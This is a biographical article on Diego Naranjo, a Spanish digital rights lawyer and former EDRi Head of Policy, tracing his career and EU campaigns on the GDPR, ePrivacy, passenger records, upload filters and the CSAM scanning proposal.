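# Diego Naranjo: digital rights lawyer and former Head of Policy at European Digital Rights

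## Legal training and the path to Brussels, up to 2014

Diego Naranjo is a Spanish human rights lawyer who specialises in digital rights, meaning rights such as privacy and free expression as they apply to digital technology. He is best known for his nine years at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups that campaigns on European Union technology law from an office in Brussels. He joined EDRi in October 2014 as a policy advisor, served as its Head of Policy from September 2019 to January 2024, and has worked as an independent adviser since.

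The EU wrote most of its present technology law between those dates. When Naranjo arrived, governments were still arguing over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), now the EU's main law on personal data. A month before he left, negotiators reached a deal on the EU's AI Act. EDRi campaigned on both and on much of the legislation in between, and Naranjo went from working on individual laws to coordinating the people who worked on them.

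### Legal practice in Spain

Naranjo began his career as a lawyer in Spain. His biography at the EMAlumni Association, the graduates' body of his master's programme, places this work before all his international posts. None of his published biographies names a firm, a city or a year. In September 2021, EDRi's staff page, *Our Team*, listed migration law, labour law and international criminal law as the fields he had worked in before digital rights. The first two fit a Spanish legal practice, while the third probably refers to his later time at a war crimes tribunal. By 2021, the topics he followed at EDRi included the surveillance of workers, which overlaps with labour law.

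He also co-founded Grupo 17 de Marzo, a human rights organisation of lawyers in Seville. *Grupo 17 de Marzo*, a profile on the site of the Grassroots Justice Network, an international network of legal activists, contains the group's description of itself, which is much more militant than anything EDRi publishes. The lawyers call themselves a social movement of resistance and see the law as a weapon for changing society, even as "an instrument of rebellion". They use direct legal action and what the rough English version calls "call reporting", which probably means public denunciation, and they put the rights of the weak and collective rights first. The group existed by March 2012, when it joined the network, but the profile doesn't include a founding date or the founders' names. The claim that Naranjo co-founded it comes from his own biographies.

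### The master's in Venice and Athens

Naranjo took the European Master's in Human Rights and Democratisation (EMA) in the 2010/2011 academic year. Students spend the first semester together in Venice and the second at one of the partner universities. According to *20years of ema*, an anniversary volume from the Global Campus of Human Rights, professors from those universities came to teach in a monastery on the Lido and worked out a joint curriculum and a common grading system. The programme's institutional base was the European Inter-University Centre for Human Rights and Democratisation, an association under Italian law.

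Naranjo spent the second semester at Panteion University in Athens and wrote his thesis under Stelios Perrakis and Maria Daniella Marouda. The programme's repository lists the author as Diego Javier Naranjo Barroso. The name, programme and year match, and his Twitter handle, DNBSevilla, fits both the initials and Seville, the city of Grupo 17 de Marzo.

In his thesis, *Watching the watchmen*, Naranjo Barroso (2011) treats NGOs, social movements, individual activists and human rights field officers as a single category, "human rights defenders". The main international text on defenders is a United Nations declaration; EU guidelines and various national instruments followed, with mixed results. He argues that defenders improve human rights where they work and face risks for it, including criminalisation, violence and disappearance. In his view, existing protection mechanisms help, but states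 and institutions need to strengthen them and keep them up to date, because protecting defenders helps protect everyone else's rights.

The abstract does not mention technology, but the worry about governments treating activists as criminals reappears in talks Naranjo gave on surveillance six years later. His definition of defenders would have included a group of Seville lawyers who called themselves a social movement, so he was partly writing about people like himself.

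### Three posts before Brussels

The years between his master's and EDRi are the least documented of his career. When EDRi (2019) announced his promotion, it included a biography listing three earlier employers: the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the EU Fundamental Rights Agency and the Free Software Foundation Europe. Two conference pages list the same three in the same order: re:publica's *Diego Naranjo*, from a 2017 Berlin festival on digital society, and CCC's *Diego Naranjo*, from the 2018 congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. No biography gives dates for these posts or describes his work at the tribunal or the agency.

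According to the 2017 page, Naranjo had specialised in human rights law for "the last six years". That goes back to his master's and suggests that he held all three posts between mid-2011 and October 2014, so he would have spent only a short time at each institution. The 2018 page repeats the phrase unchanged, so the six-year figure is only approximate.

The United Nations set up the tribunal in The Hague in 1993 to try people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide in the Yugoslav wars. The Fundamental Rights Agency, in Vienna, collects data on fundamental rights across the EU and advises EU institutions and national governments; it does not rule on individual complaints. Naranjo began to follow EDRi's work closely during his time at the agency, as he recalled in his farewell text for EDRi (2023).

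More is known about Naranjo's internship at the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity that promotes software anyone may use, study, share and improve. For its twentieth anniversary, FSFE (2022) interviewed him and seven other former interns, several of whom also went on to work in technology law or EU policy. He said the internship taught him how the free software community organises, how to run campaigns and workshops, and how to deal with legal questions about free software. Campaigning was a large part of his later job at EDRi, so this was probably the most direct preparation of the three.

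He kept some of the FSFE's ideas. He told the interviewers that EDRi used free software wherever it could and had adopted the FSFE's slogan "public money, public code", the demand that software paid for with public funds should be free for the public to use. But he thought the FSFE's focus was too narrow. He wanted it to work on hardware, infrastructure and digital sovereignty too, because focusing on software alone left out the power of Big Tech, mass surveillance, surveillance-based advertising and the planned obsolescence of devices. By then he had spent seven years in Brussels, and his criticism probably came more from those years than from the internship.

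### EDRi when he arrived

EDRi was founded in 2002 and has had a Brussels office since 2009. It is a federation of organisations, many of them national. A small staff in Brussels follows EU legislation on the members' behalf and discusses each proposal with them in working groups. The European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska from EDRi* describes the network as a collective of NGOs, experts, advocates and academics. EDRi had 35 member NGOs in 21 European countries in mid-2017, and more than 50 members, affiliates and observers by the end of 2023.

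Naranjo estimated that EDRi's office in 2014 was a third of its 2023 size. The staff page of September 2021 lists fifteen people, including an intern. If the office was about that large two years later, he joined a team of roughly five. He remembered being surprised at how far its influence exceeded its size, and at how journalists and policy-makers took note of its positions. In his farewell he compared EDRi to a digital David facing several Goliaths (Big Tech, intelligence agencies and the copyright industries) when it was "the only digital-only organisation in Brussels". That may be a little generous, since the international digital rights group Access Now already had staff in the city, but there were far fewer such groups there than when he left.

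Naranjo co-wrote *Human Rights Violations Online*, a study that EDRi prepared for the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU. The study is dated 4 December 2014, about two months after he started his new job.

### How an EU law is made, and where an advocate comes in

Much of EDRi's work follows the calendar of EU legislation. In June 2017 Naranjo explained that work to a Spanish-speaking audience in slides on digital activism. He arranged them as a set menu, with EDRi as the starter, activism as the main course, and the EU legislative process as an optional dessert.

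The main part of Naranjo's presentation listed reasons to care: people "accept" surveillance by agreeing to terms they have not read, and governments use anti-terrorism and pro-copyright measures against migrants and activists. One slide on how well Facebook knows its users listed ten likes for a colleague, 150 for a parent or relative, 300 for a spouse, and beyond that "only Facebook". The numbers match a 2015 experiment by the psychologists Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, in which a computer model needed that many likes to judge someone's personality better than the colleague, relative or spouse could. The experiment measured scores on a personality questionnaire, which is much less than knowing a person. Another slide listed "predictive" policing, price discrimination, and social services that automatically refuse unemployment benefit. Naranjo listed automated decisions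 by public authorities as a risk four years before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

An EU law normally begins with the European Commission, the EU's executive, which has a near-monopoly on proposing legislation. The European Parliament and the Council must then agree on the same text. Citizens elect the members of the Parliament directly, while the Council is made up of ministers from the national governments.

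In Parliament, a committee handles the proposal. One member, the rapporteur, drafts the committee's position, and "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups negotiate over it. Members propose amendments, sometimes in large numbers; the GDPR drew nearly 4,000. The committee votes, and the full Parliament can then confirm or change the result. Meanwhile, national officials in the Council go through the proposal article by article until enough governments support a common position. For most proposals, that takes 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population.

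The two positions usually differ, and negotiators from Parliament and Council settle the differences in a trilogue, a series of closed meetings with the Commission. Parliament and Council then vote on the agreed text. The treaties allow up to three readings, but most laws now pass at the first, so a law usually gets its final wording in the trilogue.

An advocate has different openings at each stage:

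- **Before the proposal**, the Commission consults the public and studies the likely effects. An idea that never enters the draft does not have to be fought later.
- **In committee**, an advocate can send members ready-written amendments and advice on how to vote on everyone else's. This is laborious. When Naranjo left EDRi he said he looked forward to some peace after nine years of, among other things, "late-night comments on amendments".
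- **In the Council**, access is harder, because officials meet in private and take instructions from their capitals. Here a federation has an advantage over a single Brussels office, since a member group can go to its own ministry, in its own language.
- **During the trilogue**, an outsider can write to the negotiators, brief journalists and work from leaked drafts, but has no seat in the room.

The time between legislative stages matters too. The FSFE published *IEA*, a 2023 statement on a law about how public administrations' computer systems work together, after two parliamentary committees had given their opinions and before the expected plenary vote. It asked lawmakers to keep the committees' gains and to give the free software community a place on the law's governing board. It also criticised the Council for wanting to exclude outside groups. The trilogue was still ahead, so the FSFE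 had time to press both Parliament and the Council.

Once adopted, an EU regulation such as the GDPR applies directly in every member state. A directive binds each state to a result and leaves it to pass national legislation that achieves it, usually within about two years. A directive therefore gives advocates a second round of lobbying, in each national parliament. In his June 2017 slides, Naranjo warned about the PNR Directive, which requires airlines to hand passenger name records to national authorities, under the heading "I know what you'll do next summer". The EU had adopted it in April 2016, but Spanish activists could still campaign on it because member states had until May 2018 to write it into national law. Spain did so only in 2020.

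Naranjo listed five steps in the legislative process and added a sixth outside it, "activist litigation", in which opponents of a law that has passed ask a court to strike it down. Digital Rights Ireland, an EDRi member, had successfully challenged the Data Retention Directive, which made telecoms companies store records of everyone's calls and internet connections. The EU's Court of Justice declared the whole directive invalid in April 2014, six months before Naranjo started in Brussels.

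## Policy advisor at EDRi, 2014 to 2019: data protection, ePrivacy and copyright

Naranjo spent his first five years at EDRi on data protection, surveillance and copyright. EDRi's annual report for 2015 lists six staff in Brussels, including the executive director, Joe McNamee, and two advocacy managers, Naranjo and Maryant Fernández Pérez. By 2017 his title was Senior Policy Advisor. Because the office was so small, an article with his name on it is good evidence that he followed the law it discusses himself, but EDRi developed its positions jointly with its members.

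In 2014 Naranjo co-wrote *Human Rights Violations Online*, a study for the Council of Europe. The Council can't regulate internet companies directly, but it drafts conventions and recommendations for its member states, and its court in Strasbourg hears complaints against them. Its governments had already adopted a guide to human rights for internet users in April 2014. Most of what Naranjo published after the study concerned EU legislation.

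### The last year of the GDPR negotiations

The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, and Parliament adopted its position in March 2014, seven months before Naranjo arrived. The Council had not yet agreed on its position.

In March 2015 EDRi and three other groups published *Broken Badly*, an analysis of leaked Council drafts. Their main complaint was about purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may use personal data only for the purpose it collected them for, or a related one. For example, a supermarket may use loyalty-card data to run its loyalty scheme, but may not sell them to a health insurer looking for customers who eat badly. One Council proposal would have let a company pass data to a third party, which could reuse them for an unrelated purpose if it judged that it had a "legitimate interest" in doing so. The groups also objected to lower fines, limits on collective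 complaints, and wide freedom for governments to profile citizens. Another draft rule would have let companies decide whether a data breach was risky enough that they had to tell the people affected.

In June, Naranjo wrote in EDRi's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2015) that most of the March criticisms still applied, but he expected the clause on incompatible reuse to be dropped because many governments opposed it. He was more worried about the "one-stop shop", which was meant to give people and businesses a single point of contact for cross-border complaints. The Council wanted at least two national authorities to reach consensus on each case, and he thought this would make enforcement slow and uneven.

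Negotiators reached a deal on 15 December 2015, and national ambassadors confirmed it three days later, according to the Council of the EU's *EU data protection reform* (2015). Measured against *Broken Badly*, EDRi did reasonably well on the basics. The clause on incompatible reuse was removed, and the preamble ruled out silence and pre-ticked boxes as forms of consent. The maximum fine was 4% of worldwide turnover, not the 5% Parliament had wanted. Non-profit groups can complain and sue for people who ask them to, but can act on their own initiative only where national law allows it. The final text kept the "high risk" threshold for telling people about a breach and most of the cross-border procedure.

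In EDRi's *EU Data Protection Package*, subtitled "Lacking ambition but saving the basics", EDRi and five other groups complained that the law contained more permissible exceptions than the old directive had articles (34). Industry groups thought the deal was too strict. *GDPR*, a report by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quoted one coalition calling the fines "crippling", while the direct marketers' federation feared that investors would leave Europe.

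Naranjo's worry about the one-stop shop has proved fairly well founded. Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati (2026), in *Europe’s cookie law is really a law about surveillance*, wrote that the system had a poor record against large technology companies. They were writing for EDRi, which had criticised the design from the start, but people well outside the network have also complained about slow cross-border cases.

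### Passenger name records

On 14 April 2016, Parliament approved the GDPR, which EDRi had campaigned for, and the PNR Directive, which it had campaigned against. Naranjo worked on both.

A passenger name record is the file an airline creates for a booking. It can include the itinerary, contact details, payment, seat, baggage and travel companions. Airlines must send these records to a national police unit for every flight into or out of the EU, and governments can extend this to flights within the EU. The unit checks the records against police databases and against sets of characteristics it considers suspicious. As adopted, the directive required the units to keep everyone's records for five years and mask the identifying details after six months.

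Governments argued that watchlists catch only people the police already know, while booking patterns might reveal an unknown courier, trafficker or returning fighter. They said stored records would let investigators reconstruct a suspect's journeys after an attack, and that without an EU law each country would build its own incompatible system.

EDRi objected that the measure treated every passenger as a potential suspect, and that nobody had shown evidence that it was necessary. Parliament's civil liberties committee had rejected the proposal in April 2013 over similar doubts. It reversed its position in July 2015, which EDRi attributed to the Paris attacks that January. The annual report also listed meal preferences and medical information among the data covered. That describes the proposal better than the final law, which requires the police units to delete anything revealing religion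 or health.

EDRi predicted that an unlawful directive would take years to undo, because the Court of Justice had needed eight to annul the Data Retention Directive. The ruling on passenger records came in June 2022, in a case brought by the Belgian Ligue des droits humains, and the Court did not annul this one. Instead it read the directive so narrowly that governments had to change how they used it:

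- They may cover all flights within the EU only when facing a real and present, or foreseeable, terrorist threat. Otherwise they must select particular routes or airports.
- After six months they may keep a passenger's data only if objective evidence connects that person to a risk of terrorism or serious crime.
- They may not use self-learning systems that change the screening criteria without human involvement.

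EDRi lost on whether states may collect the records at all, but the Court accepted much of its objection to keeping them for everyone.

### What the ePrivacy Regulation would have done

After the GDPR was finished, EDRi turned to the ePrivacy rules on electronic communications, which Naranjo wrote about more than any other subject in these years. While the GDPR governs what organisations do with personal data, the ePrivacy rules protect the confidentiality of messages and devices, even when the information taken can't identify anyone. The existing ePrivacy Directive dated from 2002 and covered telephone companies better than it covered WhatsApp or Skype.

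In January 2017 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the ePrivacy Directive. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) set out a general ban on anyone but the users listening to, storing, scanning or otherwise processing electronic communications, and listed exceptions.

A provider needed consent to use the content of messages. To use it for anything beyond a service that a user had requested, the provider needed the consent of everyone in the conversation and had to consult the data protection authority first. An email company could not have scanned messages to choose adverts with only its own customer's consent.

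Metadata show who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where. Providers could use them for billing, detecting fraud and maintaining service quality. They could use them for other purposes only if the user consented and anonymous data would not suffice. Afterwards they had to delete the metadata or make them anonymous.

The proposal banned outsiders from storing or reading information on phones, computers and other devices without the user's consent. This is the rule behind cookie banners, since a cookie is a small file that a website stores on a device, often to recognise the visitor later. The Commission exempted cookies needed for a service the user had asked for and cookies a site used to count its own visitors. It wanted people to give consent through browser settings, which would have removed many banners. Browsers would have had to offer an option to block third-party tracking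 and make users choose a setting at installation.

The rules were looser for the signals that phones emit when searching for a network. A shop could have tracked phones by their Wi-Fi signals if it posted a clear notice explaining the collection and how to limit it, and kept the data secure. Breaches of confidentiality would have carried fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, the same ceiling as in the GDPR.

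### Naranjo's case for a stronger text

Two weeks after the proposal, Naranjo published his response in EDRi's *e-Privacy Regulation* (2017). Its subtitle, "Good intentions but a lot of work to do", was also the title of his foreword that year in the *European Data Protection Law Review*. He thought the Commission had identified the right problems but had made its proposal weaker than a draft leaked in December 2016.

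His clearest example was the browser rule. The leaked draft required privacy "by design and by default", so a new browser would block tracking unless the user allowed it. The published version only required browsers to offer the choice, which Naranjo called "privacy by option". Most people leave settings alone, so the default largely determines how much tracking takes place. The Commission's own survey supported his position, with 89% of respondents wanting default browser settings to stop the sharing of their information.

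He also distrusted the reliance on consent, because companies might obtain it through long terms and conditions or pre-ticked boxes and then use both content and metadata for other purposes. The proposal borrowed its definition of consent from the GDPR, which had already ruled out pre-ticked boxes, so this objection was weaker than it looked. "Cookie walls", which keep visitors out of a website until they accept tracking, were a harder problem, because clicking "accept" is an explicit choice but not a very free one. Naranjo called for a ban on them in the slides of a talk from the same period.

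His remaining objections were more technical:

- The proposal took key definitions from a telecoms law that was still under negotiation, so changes there could shrink its scope. EDRi's *Proposal for amendments*, written for the parliamentary committee, put full definitions into the text instead.
- Member states could restrict confidentiality for purposes such as national security and criminal investigation. Naranjo called this one of the most worrying parts.
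- The article on remedies left out collective redress. It referred to the GDPR's rules on individual complaints and lawsuits but skipped the next article, which lets organisations act for the people affected.

In his talk *Track or be tracked?*, Naranjo put the case more bluntly. He wanted lawmakers to regulate tracking itself instead of particular tools, since companies that can no longer use cookies can switch to device fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its combination of settings. He cited an American government survey in which 45% of households had avoided some online activities because of privacy and security fears. He caricatured the other side, saying that telecoms companies, advertisers and publishers wanted "Big Data and profiling to create jobs and innovation" and that some policy-makers liked "innovation and data flows and stuff!!!!"

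One slide lists questions he had not settled. He asked what could replace "free" services if people refused to pay for them, and whether bringing encrypted messaging apps under the law would be dangerous or good for privacy. He probably worried that the law's exceptions for governments would apply to the apps as well. Part of the answer came after December 2020, when a separate telecoms law brought these apps under the old directive. This gave users a new protection, but governments immediately had to weaken it with a special exemption so that providers could scan private messages for child abuse material.

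The EU's data protection authorities, who would have had to enforce the proposed ePrivacy Regulation, shared many of his objections. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 01/2017 on the Proposed Regulation for the ePrivacy Regulation (2002/58/EC)* (2017) expressed grave concern about Wi-Fi tracking, the analysis of content and metadata, default settings, and cookie walls. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2017) supported the proposal but called the complexity of its rules "daunting".

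### The industry's reply and eight years of deadlock

As early as the Commission's 2016 consultation, 63.4% of industry respondents opposed separate confidentiality rules for electronic communications, while 83.4% of citizens and civil society groups supported them.

The companies wanted different things. ETNO, the association of large telecoms operators, welcomed the extension of confidentiality to all messaging services, which would bind its internet competitors too. But it wanted closer alignment with the GDPR, which lets organisations process data on several grounds besides consent, including legitimate interest. Operators wanted similar freedom with metadata. Newspaper publishers feared for their advertising income and argued that browser-level consent would give more power to Google, which makes the most popular browser. That was a serious objection, and EDRi's preferred default would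 have strengthened it.

McNamee had little patience with the claim that the GDPR was enough. In *Joe McNamee moves on from EDRi*, Baker asked him about groups that had fought the GDPR and now praised it as a reason to stop there. McNamee didn't think that argument had worked especially well. He thought confusion had worked better, particularly in national capitals where civil society was weak.

The ePrivacy proposal stalled among national governments. Parliament's civil liberties committee adopted its position in October 2017, nine months after the proposal. On 31 May 2018, EDRi, Access Now and Privacy International met the national officials handling it in the Council. Naranjo reported on the meeting in EDRi's *Civil society calls for protection of communications confidentiality* (2018). The groups asked for protection of metadata, an end to cookie walls, and privacy by default in hardware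 as well as software. They also wanted the Council to finish that year.

The result came only in February 2021 and went against them on several points. According to the Council of the EU's *Confidentiality of electronic communications* (2021), providers could in certain cases reuse metadata without consent for a purpose compatible with the original one. Websites could require users to accept cookies for access if the same provider offered an equivalent service without them. Software makers would only be encouraged to help users manage their consent.

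That September Naranjo, by then Head of Policy, signed a civil society letter in which EDRi (2021) and its allies again asked the negotiators for privacy by default and urged them not to use broad security exemptions to get round the Court's data retention rulings. Parliament and Council never resolved their differences. In February 2025 the Commission dropped the proposal because it did not expect lawmakers and governments to approve it, as Reuters' *EU ditches plans to regulate tech patents, AI liability, online privacy* (2025) reported. The formal notice, the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), followed in October.

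EDRi blamed advertising technology companies, telecoms operators and some member states in *The ePrivacy Regulation proposal has been withdrawn* (2025). Lobbying clearly mattered, but many governments also wanted providers to keep metadata for the police, which a strong confidentiality law would have made harder. Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati later gave a more careful account, in which industry, governments and the Commission often had conflicting interests but all pressed for exceptions to confidentiality. The 2002 directive is still in force, and the Commission now wants to move part of its cookie rule into the GDPR.

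### Upload filters for copyright and terrorist content

While the ePrivacy talks stalled, the EU moved faster on two laws about what people post online. The Commission proposed a copyright directive in September 2016 and a regulation on terrorist content in September 2018. EDRi opposed both because it expected them to make platforms install upload filters.

The simplest filters look for copies. A rightsholder supplies a song or film, and software reduces it to a fingerprint, a short code that survives small changes such as compression. The platform computes a fingerprint for each upload, compares it with the stored ones, and can block the upload if they match. Platforms use similar databases to find known terrorist videos, and trained classifiers for material nobody has catalogued yet. A fingerprint can show that a clip contains a certain song, but not whether the clip is a parody. A match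 with a known execution video doesn't show whether a terrorist or a journalist posted it.

In December 2018 Naranjo and his EDRi colleague Andreea Belu spoke at the Chaos Communication Congress on "the battle to control our bodies, speech and communications". In their abstract, reproduced on TheTVDB, an online database of television and video, they predicted that once platforms have filters for copyright or terrorist content, "they will be used for anything else". Building a system that inspects every upload is expensive, but using it for a new purpose then requires only a new list of forbidden material, which a government can easily request. They also linked filtering to ePrivacy, arguing that people need devices that protect them by default if software is going to police what they publish.

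Microsoft had helped develop image matching to find child abuse photographs in 2009, and in 2016 it joined Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in applying the same idea to terrorist material through a shared database. This precedent already supported the prediction, though "anything else" was too strong, because the first extension was to another category of serious crime and companies made it voluntarily, under political pressure.

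Rightsholders saw the copyright directive as a matter of fair payment. Platforms such as YouTube earned advertising money from music that users uploaded, and the law generally protected them from liability until someone reported a particular file. Subscription services had to buy licences before playing any music. The music industry called this difference in payment the "value gap". It also pointed out that YouTube had run its own matching system since 2007, so the technology was feasible and not new.

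The EU adopted the copyright directive in April 2019. Under its Article 17, large sharing platforms are liable for users' uploads unless they have made their best efforts to get a licence, to keep out works that rightsholders have identified, and to stop removed works from returning. The article does not use the word "filter" and rules out general monitoring. It also protects quotation, criticism and parody, and gives users a right to complain. Poland challenged it, and in 2022 the Court of Justice upheld it while accepting that large platforms would in practice need automatic filtering. The Court added that a filter unable to tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones would violate freedom of expression. EDRi was therefore right that the law would require filtering in practice, though the Court limited how it could be used.

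The terrorist content regulation, adopted in 2021, gives platforms one hour to remove material after an order from a national authority. Platforms that attract terrorist content must take further measures against it. The 2018 proposal would have let authorities impose automated tools, but under the final law companies choose their own measures and need not use such tools. McNamee had told Baker that this law and the copyright law would still have an effect in practice even if the Court struck them down, because nervous companies would keep filtering. The Court did not strike down the copyright law, so his prediction about it is untested.

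### Work in Madrid and requests for documents

Naranjo also advised the Spanish government in 2017 and 2018, as one of seven members of an expert group on digital rights at the Ministry of Energy, Tourism and Digital Agenda. A new government abolished the ministry in June 2018 when it reorganised its departments. CCC's speaker page from that December still lists him as a member, but doesn't mention any report or recommendation from the group. Also in December, Spain passed a data protection law with a chapter on digital rights, including net neutrality and the right to disconnect from work. Lawmakers added that chapter in parliament, and the timing alone is not enough evidence to credit the group with it.

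AsktheEU, a website where people can publicly request documents from EU institutions, lists about seven requests from Naranjo between 2015 and 2020. In September 2015 he withdrew a request to the Commission about the GDPR. The Council answered another GDPR request in part that November, during the last weeks of negotiations on the regulation.

On copyright, he requested correspondence between commissioners, their offices and the Commission's departments, and obtained some of it in March 2017 after asking for a review of the first decision. He requested further documents on the "value gap", and then everything about how officials had handled one of his earlier requests. The site still marked that last request "long overdue" in January 2026, possibly only because nobody had updated the label. In 2020 he made two requests about the Council's working group on terrorism, which discussed its files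 in private. He received everything he had requested in the first one in May, and part of what he had requested in the second in November.

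## Head of Policy, 2019 to January 2024: encryption, facial recognition and the AI Act

Naranjo became EDRi's Head of Policy in September 2019, after an open recruitment process. EDRi expected him to design and carry out its policy strategy and to keep the policy team's work in line with the organisation's overall aims. In his farewell text he described preparing work plans, setting priorities in an "ongoing tsunami of digital policies", and representing EDRi before policy-makers. When he wrote it, his team had five permanent senior policy advisors. Social Europe, an online magazine that has published his articles since 2021, lists him as Head of Policy from 2014 to 2024, but he held the title for a little over four years.

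EDRi's September 2021 staff page lists Sarah Chander as the lead on artificial intelligence, including the AI Act, and Ella Jakubowska as the lead on biometric surveillance. Jan Penfrat covered platform regulation, and Chloé Berthélémy police access to data. Naranjo supervised all of them and himself followed encryption, the ePrivacy Regulation, legislation on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and worker surveillance. EDRi's positions from these years are therefore weaker evidence of his own work than those from his first years there.

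### How the CSAM Regulation would have reached encrypted messages

In summer 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption from the ePrivacy Directive that let email and chat companies keep scanning messages for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). On 11 May 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent law, the CSAM Regulation, which opponents call "Chat Control".

The proposal would have allowed scanning, until then voluntary, to be made compulsory. If a national authority found a significant risk that people were using a service for child abuse, it could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order. The company would then have to search its service for up to two years, or up to one year for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. As Fortune (2022) reported, the Commission wanted companies to detect known images, new images and grooming. Fingerprint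 matching works only for known images. Detecting new images and grooming requires software that classifies unfamiliar photographs and conversations as likely abuse or not, and it makes more mistakes.

End-to-end encryption makes such an order much harder to carry out. In an app such as Signal, the sender's phone scrambles each message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The company's servers carry the scrambled version, which can't be used for matching. The company could keep a key, but then the encryption would no longer be end-to-end. Otherwise the check has to run on a phone, either before the sender's phone scrambles the message or after the recipient's phone unscrambles it. Engineers call this client-side scanning. The Commission left the choice of technology to companies but did not exempt encrypted services.

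People use encrypted messaging apps so that nobody else learns what they write. Client-side scanning defeats that purpose because the phone reports matches to a third party. Its supporters can still say that it is compatible with encryption, since it leaves the encryption itself intact. In a 2021 paper, cited in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), security researchers argued that the technique amounts to bulk interception spread across every device.

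### Naranjo's case against scanning

Naranjo published his main article on the subject, *Online surveillance thrives when fear takes over*, on 5 January 2022, four months before the proposal. He accused governments of using fears of political violence and child abuse to attack encryption. He listed people who depend on it, including journalists, whistleblowers, and survivors of abuse looking for advice online.

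Naranjo's main argument was that the law should require a government to get a judge's approval before obtaining someone's messages, and that the request should be narrow and based on reasonable suspicion. He thought scanning everyone "just in case" reversed the presumption of innocence. He did not think it mattered much that companies were doing the scanning "voluntarily".

He also repeated a concern he had raised about upload filters in 2018, that a tool built to find one kind of material can easily be used to find another. This time his examples were environmental and racial-justice activists. Finally, he argued that scanning mostly finds images of harm that has already happened, and that prevention, including education and social services, would protect children better. This argument is weaker than the others, because detecting grooming is meant to stop abuse before it happens, and an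 old image can lead the police to a child who is still in danger.

In the article, Naranjo presented the temporary law as part of an attack on encryption, but the law mostly concerned services that could already read their users' messages. Apple provided a better example in 2021, when it announced that it would check photographs on users' devices before they reached its cloud storage. It paused the plan after protests from researchers and some of its employees, and dropped it in December 2022.

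In autumn 2022, Naranjo and Jakubowska wrote an opinion piece for the news site Context. It used figures that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had obtained on reports the Irish police received in 2020 from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body that collects reports from internet companies. Only 20% of the reports contained CSAM, and fewer than 10% gave the police something to act on. At least one in ten was a false alarm, such as a video of children playing on a beach. The police kept data on people even after clearing them.

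These figures are hard to reconcile with the Commission's claim that false reports were negligible. But they do not give a precise error rate for scanning, because as many as 70% of the reports were in neither group and some reports did not come from automated scans. The two authors wanted governments to fund the hotlines that get abuse material taken down, and programmes that reach potential abusers before they contact a child.

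Jakubowska also spoke publicly for EDRi about the proposal. In EDRi's *European Commission’s online CSAM proposal fails to find right solutions*, she asked what would stop governments from making companies scan for political opposition next.

### The case for detection

Supporters of the proposal pointed to how much companies find when they look. Carnegie Endowment (2021) put the number of reports at 23,000 in 2010 and over 725,000 in 2019. It called these figures global, but they match the Commission's count of reports concerning the EU. More than 94% of the cases were on Facebook and its other services. If Facebook went ahead with end-to-end encryption, the company and the police would be unable to detect about 70% of them.

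More than 70 child rights organisations signed a letter supporting the proposal, according to Pingen's *New Controversies around Proposal to Combat Child Sexual Abuse Online* (2022). Police and child-protection advocates argued that encrypted apps had made secrecy too convenient, whereas the dark web is harder to use, which limits the scale of abuse. The Parliament Magazine's *The end of encryption as we know it?* cited a survey of more than 30,000 anonymous offenders by the Finnish group Protect Children, in which 29% said they had used messaging apps to find, view or share child sexual abuse material.

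This was a serious problem for the alternatives Naranjo preferred. Hotlines can remove material someone has found, but they can't look inside private messages. He answered that a court should authorise searches of particular suspects, which means accepting that the police will miss abusers nobody suspects yet.

The EU's data protection authorities shared his main concern. In a joint opinion announced in July 2022, they called child sexual abuse a particularly serious crime but warned that the proposal posed risks to fundamental rights (EDPB, *Proposal to combat child sexual abuse online presents serious risks*, 2022).

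### Where the CSAM Regulation stands in late 2026

Parliament adopted its position in November 2023, while Naranjo was still Head of Policy. The position protected end-to-end encryption and allowed detection orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judge's approval. Two years later, on 26 November 2025, the Council, which represents national governments, approved a mandate without the obligation to scan, according to a report quoted by Tsai (2025) in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*.

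The Council now wants to let companies choose whether to scan all their users, while Parliament wants to require them to scan suspects (Meister, 2026, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*). Parliament's version is close to what Naranjo asked for in January 2022. EDRi and many other groups had asked for it too, so nobody can attribute it to him in particular.

Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) reports that the sixth political trilogue, in September 2026, produced agreement only on a planned EU centre against child abuse. Governments worried that companies would find fewer cases if they could search only individual users. The temporary exemption had expired in the spring. In July, governments adopted a new one, valid until 2028, that excludes end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning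 regime until 2028*, 2026).

By November the talks were going badly enough that the Irish Council presidency considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of its political groups, according to a German diplomatic cable described by Rudl (2026) in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. The presidency denied having contacted the group leaders.

Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the law, but that is no longer certain. Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* on 2 December that the presidency had proposed deleting the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German bar association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. On 1 December, Breyer (2026) publicised an open letter by nearly 600 security and privacy scientists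 against indiscriminate scanning in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. Negotiators plan to finish on 8 December, but they still disagree on the main points.

### Big Tech and the surveillance of workers

Naranjo wrote two other articles for Social Europe while at EDRi. In *Workplace, public space*, published on 2 June 2021, he and Oliver Roethig, head of the service workers' union federation UNI Europa, argued that surveillance threatens workers' ability to organise. They cited Amazon's monitoring of its workers' private Facebook groups and its use of Covid-19 health tracking on at least 340,000 workers.

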